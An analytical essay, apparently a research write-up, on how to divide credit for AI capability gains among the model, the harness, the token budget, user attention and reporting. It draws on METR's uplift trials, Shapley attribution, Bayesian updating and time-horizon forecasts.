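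The trial controlled attention unusually well. Everyone had the same four hours of training in using AI, the same laboratory hours and no outside help, and the staff who judged the samples did not know who had used AI. The difference between the groups therefore measures the effect of AI access on novices under those conditions. Participants could choose among models from three companies, so the difference can't be attributed to any one model. Two new models became available during the study, GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. Comparing results before and after those dates can't isolate the new models' effect, because participants were more experienced by then and were working on different tasks.

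Within the AI group, people who used more tokens were not clearly more likely to succeed at growing cells, the task with the most successes (odds ratio 1.39, confidence interval 0.71 to 2.73). But participants chose how much to use the AI, and those who were struggling may have asked more questions, which would hide a benefit of heavier use. To measure that benefit, the team would have had to randomise the amount of use too.

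### When people refuse the old tools

Random assignment works only if people accept the condition they are assigned. METR (2026) found it increasingly difficult to get experienced software developers to do so. Participants described each task before METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI for it. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. When METR started a new round in August, more developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

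The developers and tasks missing from METR's new study are probably the ones that AI helps most, so METR thinks its new estimates understate the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. For ten developers from the first study, tasks now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). For 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). Developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long a task had taken.

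The change from 19% slower to 18% faster may not be due only to a year of better models, because the harnesses, the participants, the pay and the choice of tasks also changed. METR considers a real improvement likely, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of it.

METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay and fixed tasks that participants do not choose. It could also assign each developer to work with or without AI for the whole study. That would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to join.

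Participants should refuse less often in a trial that compares old and new models, because everyone gets some AI and nobody is told which version. The trial could still go wrong if mathematicians recognise the old model and give up early. The researcher can limit this problem by choosing the list of problems before assigning the models, and by counting every abandoned problem as a failure for the model assigned to it. The result would then include the effect of people giving up, so the researcher should also record how long each person kept trying.

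## Dividing the credit and using it in a forecast

Even if the trial or the crossed design gives clean results, there may be no single answer to what share of the improvement was due to the model. The table shows invented success rates on one fixed list of problems.

| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 15% |
| New model | 20% | 40% |

The two changes together add 30 points. The new model adds 10 points for users who still have the old harness and 25 for users who already have the new one. The new harness adds 5 points with the old model and 20 with the new one. Made separately, the changes add 10 and 5 points, or 15 in total. The other 15 are the interaction, which appears only when someone makes both changes, so there is no fact about which change produced it.

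### Averaging over the order of the changes

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a joint gain among partners. Each partner receives its average contribution over all the orders in which the partners could have joined. With two changes there are two orders:

*model* = (10 + 25) / 2 = 17.5 points

*harness* = (5 + 20) / 2 = 12.5 points

Shapley's rule gives each of two changes its separate gain plus half of their interaction. It is the only rule with all four of these properties: the shares always add up to the total, a change that never makes a difference gets nothing, two changes with identical effects get equal shares, and a change's shares on separate lists of problems add up to its share on the combined list.

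The shares still depend on how the analyst describes the changes. Suppose the new harness has two new parts, a search tool and a proof checker, and neither helps without the other. An analyst who counts them as separate changes has six orders to average over. The new model adds 25 points in the two orders where it comes last and 10 points in the other four. Its share falls from 17.5 points to 15, although the system is the same.

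The size of the interaction also depends on whether effects are measured in percentage points or as ratios. The new model alone doubles the success rate, and the new harness alone multiplies it by 1.5. If these effects multiplied, the rate with both would be 30%, so on the ratio scale only the step from 30% to 40% is interaction. If the rate with both had been 30%, an analyst working in percentage points would have reported an interaction of 5 points, while one working in ratios would have reported none.

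In the image-generator trial by Jahani and colleagues, the new model accounted for about half of the total improvement when measured with the old prompts, but 88% when measured with prompts people had written for the new model. Its Shapley share, calculated from the same images, is about 70%.

An average like this suits accounting, where the shares have to add up and the order of the changes is arbitrary. A laboratory might use it to divide a bonus between its training team and its product team, or a historian might use it to summarise twenty releases. It is a poor guide to a decision, because each user in the example gains either 10 or 25 points from the new model, and none gains 17.5. Testers should therefore publish the four cells, since readers can calculate the average from them but not the reverse. The table needs eight cells if budget is added as a third change and 16 if attention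 is added as a fourth, so most real tables will have gaps. Testers should then say which cells are missing instead of dividing up credit they have not measured.

### When the product is the proper unit

Some people object to dividing the credit at all, because companies now develop the model and the harness together. An argument from Zhang and colleagues supports this objection. They argue that people read a benchmark score as a measure of the model, of progress in the field or of the complete agent, and that only the last reading is well defined. On this view, the success rate of the old model in the new harness is of little interest, because nobody sells that combination.

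The objection holds for decisions about the complete product. A hospital choosing between two assistants needs to know how each performs as sold. A regulator approving one for a particular use should test it with the tools and limits it will have in that use. Neither gains much from knowing how the model would perform in other software.

Crediting a model and its harness, the software around it, as one unit fails when somebody can change one and keep the other. Customers who use a model through an API, which connects it to their own software, supply their own harness. Anyone can build a new harness for an open-weight model, and so could a thief who stole the weights of a closed one. A forecaster also needs to credit the model and harness separately if they improve at different rates.

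Testers can determine by experiment how closely a model depends on its own company's harness. In February, METR (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex, and compared the results with those from its own general-purpose harnesses. METR resampled its data many times to estimate the uncertainty. Claude Code beat METR's simple loop in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would give. Codex beat Triframe, a METR harness in which copies of the model propose and rate each action, in only 14.5%.

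So these two products had no measurable advantage on METR's tasks. Part of the reason may be that companies design them for work with a person present. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, though no user was present. METR also tested the general version of GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which might work better in Codex, but it doubted that switching would even double the time horizon. Preliminary results suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in the simple loop and GPT-5 did better in Triframe. This interaction is a reason to test more than one harness, but it is weak evidence that a model and its company's product are inseparable.

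### What each explanation predicts

The explanations for a cluster of successes disagree about what should happen next, so later observations can help to choose between them.

| Main cause | What should follow | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The higher success rate lasts after the excitement fades, and later releases raise it again | The older model does as well with the same harness, budget and tries |
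| Harness | Older models improve when users put them in the new software | Older models gain nothing from it, or the rate rose before anyone had it |
| Attention | A burst of solutions fades as the easy problems run out | The success rate per attempt rises on a fixed list, with equally skilled users |
| Reporting | The rise vanishes in sweeps, which count every result | Sweeps before and after show the same rise |

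None of these tests is decisive when causes interact. In the invented grid, the new harness adds only 5 points to the old model, which a small trial could easily miss. The tester might then dismiss the harness, although it adds 20 points to the new model.

How the credit is divided makes a large difference to a forecast. January's pace was about 16 AI-credited Erdős solutions a month. If attention was the cause, 40 problems were within reach, and users solve 40% of the remaining ones each month, the monthly counts would be about 16, 10, 6, 3, 2 and 1, or 38 in half a year. If a new model also puts another 40 problems within reach after three months, the total is about 69. Extending January's pace would give 96, although all three forecasts have the same count for the first month.

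A better harness raises the ability of models that are already in use, which a forecaster could overlook. Moalla and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 on the 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition. It solved seven in their harness, h1, and four in an earlier harness, Numina, without access to other companies' models. Twelve problems are too few for a precise comparison. GPT-5.2, the model at the centre of the January story, solved all 12 in h1. It used $81.52 of computing on the hardest problem, for which Numina's team had designed a special procedure with a budget of $1,000.

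It is less clear whether harness gains will last. Moalla and colleagues expect elaborate harnesses to lose their advantage as newer models learn the strategies those harnesses impose. If so, some of today's harness effect will become part of a later model effect, and a forecaster who adds the two will count some progress twice. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the harness, but on the harder questions the strongest Anthropic model gained the most from a structured harness. Zhang and colleagues point out that Anthropic redesigned parts of Claude Code as its models improved, rather than just removing them.

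### Updating on ten failures

Bayes' rule shows how far an observation should shift belief from one explanation to another. Suppose a new model has solved ten problems. Testers give its predecessor one try at each problem in the same harness, and it fails all ten.

If attention was the cause, the older model was about as good and people had merely not tried it enough. Suppose that it then had a 30% chance on each problem. (The chance is well below 100% because the new model might not solve all ten again either.) If the model was the cause, suppose that the older one had a 3% chance on each. The probabilities of ten failures are

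attention: 0.70¹⁰ ≈ 0.028

model: 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.737

The second is about 26 times the first. This *likelihood ratio* multiplies the odds, so someone who began with even odds that the model was the cause should now put them at 26 to 1, or about 96%. Someone who began at 10% should move to about 74%.

The answer depends heavily on the assumed chances and the results. If attention implied a 15% chance of success on each problem instead of 30%, a starting probability of 50% would rise to only 79%. With the original assumptions, one success by the older model would leave the probability at 65%, and two would reduce it to 12%.

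The calculation multiplies ten probabilities together, which is right only if the failures are independent. The ten problems may have a difficulty in common. They might all need one theorem that the older model handles badly, for example, so that one weakness explains every failure. To allow for this, an analyst can treat the older model's chance as the same on all ten problems but uncertain, with an average of 30% or 3%. The more uncertain it is, the more strongly the results are correlated. (The table uses the beta distribution, a standard choice for an unknown probability.)

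| Correlation between any two results | Likelihood ratio | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 96% |
| 0.2 | 5.1 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 71% |
| 1 | 1.4 | 58% |

At a correlation of 1, the ten problems are worth no more than one.

Real test results are far from independent. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data, in which each AI attempts most tasks several times. If every run were independent, with a chance of success that depended only on the AI and the length of the task, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have been all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports the same pattern for GPT-5. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third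 and had mixed results on the rest.

These figures concern repeated runs on the same task, so they are mostly a reason not to count the older model's ten tries at one problem as ten pieces of evidence. Ten different problems are better, even if some are much harder than others, as long as they don't share a weakness. METR's 228 tasks fall into 79 families of related tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian let the tasks in a family share part of their difficulty. An analyst could group mathematical problems by field or proof technique in the same way.

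A shared cause can also lie outside the problems. Suppose the harness uses a format for tool calls that the older model often gets wrong. The model might then have only a 3% chance of solving each problem, for reasons unrelated to mathematics. If someone starts by giving equal weight to attention, the model and the format mismatch, ten failures by the older model practically rule out attention but leave the other two at 49% each. Telling those two apart would require a run in a different harness.

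### Forecasts with low and high elicitation

Most forecasts of AI capability extend a line through past scores without specifying what harness and budget future models will have. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) was an early attempt to deal with this, and gave two forecasts for the same benchmark. With a simple harness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified. With the best public harness known to use it, the same model solved 62.2%.

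They first fit a straight line from a model's release date to its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They then fit a logistic curve from that rating to the benchmark score. The low-elicitation forecast used only scores from their own harness, which gave 17 models a few basic tools and stopped them after 50 messages or two million tokens. The high-elicitation forecast added the best results from public leaderboards.

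| Benchmark | Low, January 2026 | High, January 2026 | 90% reached, low | 90% reached, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 54% | 87% | January 2028 | March 2026 |
| Cybench (computer security) | 55% | 66% | June 2027 | December 2026 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the choice between low and high elicitation moves the forecast date for reaching 90% by almost two years. The gap is smaller on Cybench, probably because people had put much less work into harnesses for it. The size of the gap therefore depends partly on how much effort engineers have put into a benchmark, and a small gap doesn't prove that little ability remains to be elicited.

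The high line also mixes causes. Its data come from many harnesses, and the builders of later leaderboard entries had learned from earlier ones. Extending the line means assuming that harnesses will keep improving along with models, and it doesn't show how much each contributes. The low line keeps the harness fixed, so it is closer to a forecast of the model effect, but few serious users would choose the system it describes.

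There is little evidence so far on how well these forecasts did. The forum commenter tdko put the best score on SWE-bench Verified at about 75% when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, five months before the date of the forecast. Extending a logistic curve back from 87% in January and 90% in about March gives 71% to 79% for August, so the high forecast was roughly on course at that point. According to the same comment, the scenario *AI 2027* had required 85% by the end of that month. This is only one score from a forum, though, and it can't be used to check the low forecast. To do that, someone would have to run newer models in the paper's own harness, with the same limits.

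Pimpale and colleagues had tested the method on 38 older models, and the version they chose was typically off by about 10 percentage points. In some of those tests, they forecast only two months ahead. The team also warned that their data came mostly from before models learned to use long reasoning well, which could make even the high forecast too low. For RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks on which experts score 1, they had no high-elicitation data and forecast a score of 0.73 for January 2026. Their 95% interval for when AI would reach the expert score ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

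A forecaster who gathers scores from published papers may start too low for another reason. Starace cites an audit by Gringras and Salahshoor of 4,766 evaluation papers, in which the median paper was 10.85 points behind the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the time of the evaluation. At the recent pace of about 14 points a year, that is roughly nine months of progress.

### Harness and budget in METR's time horizons

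The time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), is probably the best-known basis for such forecasts. To calculate it, METR fits the curve

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log₂(*t*)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a skilled person needs, *a* reflects the system's ability and *b* is how much the log-odds fall when the task gets twice as long. At *p* = 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(*a*/*b*).

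A harness that raises the log-odds of success on every task by *d* multiplies the horizon by 2^(*d*/*b*). GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and, as tdko reports, 25 minutes at 80%, which implies that *b* is about 0.57. A harness that raised GPT-5's success rate from 50% to 64% on tasks of about two hours, and raised the log-odds on other tasks by the same amount, would therefore double its horizon. In January METR estimated that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, so on METR's chart this change of harness alone would look like more than four months of progress.

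METR tries to get close to each model's best performance. It tests a new model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a harness for it and fixes obvious faults. It then runs the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set and checks afterwards whether the token budget was large enough. METR's earlier practice was more uniform. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* reports that most models ran in one METR harness, with slight changes for OpenAI's o1 and o1-preview. Starace notes that METR treats its published horizons as reasonable lower bounds, because better elicitation can make a very large difference.

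If measured horizons are lower bounds, the trend line still has the right slope as long as every model falls short by the same factor. If every true horizon were twice the measured one, for example, each forecast date would be one doubling time too late. The slope can be wrong if that factor changes over time. Suppose that measured horizons grow eightfold in two years, and that better harnesses account for a factor of two. The measured horizon then doubles every eight months, but it would double every 12 months with the harness held fixed. Both rates describe real progress, but the faster one will continue only if harnesses keep improving too.

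METR (2026) was able to measure part of this when it moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute developed. It ran five models on the same tasks in both.

| Model | Horizon in Vivaria | Horizon in Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
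| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

In a task-by-task comparison, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria than in Inspect, which METR took as evidence that both models were somewhat sensitive to the harness and its prompts. GPT-4o and Opus 4.5 came out about 18 months apart, and a line through those two models alone gives a doubling time of about 113 days in Vivaria and 102 in Inspect. Switching from Vivaria to Inspect therefore made progress look about a tenth faster, although most of that difference comes from GPT-4o's lower score in Inspect and could be partly noise.

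In the same update, METR also went from 170 tasks to 228, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR attributes the revised horizons mainly to the new tasks and random variation, and only a small part to the new software. (In March it also corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements.) A forecaster who compared the January estimate with the earlier one might have concluded that AI progress had accelerated, when most of the difference came from the test.

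The same multiple of the horizon also reflects different changes in ability at different lengths. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks get hardly any more difficult for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. GPT-4o's horizon lies in that range, so a small loss of ability can shorten it a lot. Its fall from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes therefore probably exaggerates the effect of the new software. The same multiple would reflect a much bigger change in ability for a model with a horizon of several hours.

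Measurements of individual releases are too imprecise to divide the credit. METR (2026) put the horizon of Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the horizon paper's main authors wrote there that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best, and that the long-run slope matters more. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles, states that the fitted curve is descriptive and has no causal interpretation. The curve can show that systems improved, but an analyst needs a crossed design to determine why.

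The token budget can change the trend more than the harness does. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the computing an agent needs grows in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, both on AISI's security tasks and on METR's software tasks. A fixed token limit therefore rules out the longest tasks, however able the model is. The Decoder describes a security exercise that takes an expert about 20 hours and that no tested model solved with fewer than 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million per expert hour. At that rate, a limit of 2.5 million tokens would rule out tasks that take an expert longer than about 1 hour 40 minutes.

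AISI uses the same limit for its own time horizons in computer security, along with a simple harness. AISI acknowledges that both choices understate what models can do, but without the limit the newest models succeed so often that it can't calculate a horizon. The limit also keeps the test the same for every model, but it holds back the newest models more. Extra tokens rarely helped older models, while AISI reports that since November 2025 the newest ones have made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger. Because of this interaction between model and budget, a trend measured under a low limit will show less progress than users with large budgets experience.

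METR, by contrast, found that raising Opus 4.5's limit from eight million tokens per task to 32 million in Claude Code barely changed the model's time horizon. METR's software tasks may need fewer tokens per hour of human work than AISI's security exercises, or Opus 4.5 may have been less able to use the extra tokens than its successors. Testing an old and a new model on both kinds of task, at both limits, would show which explanation is right.
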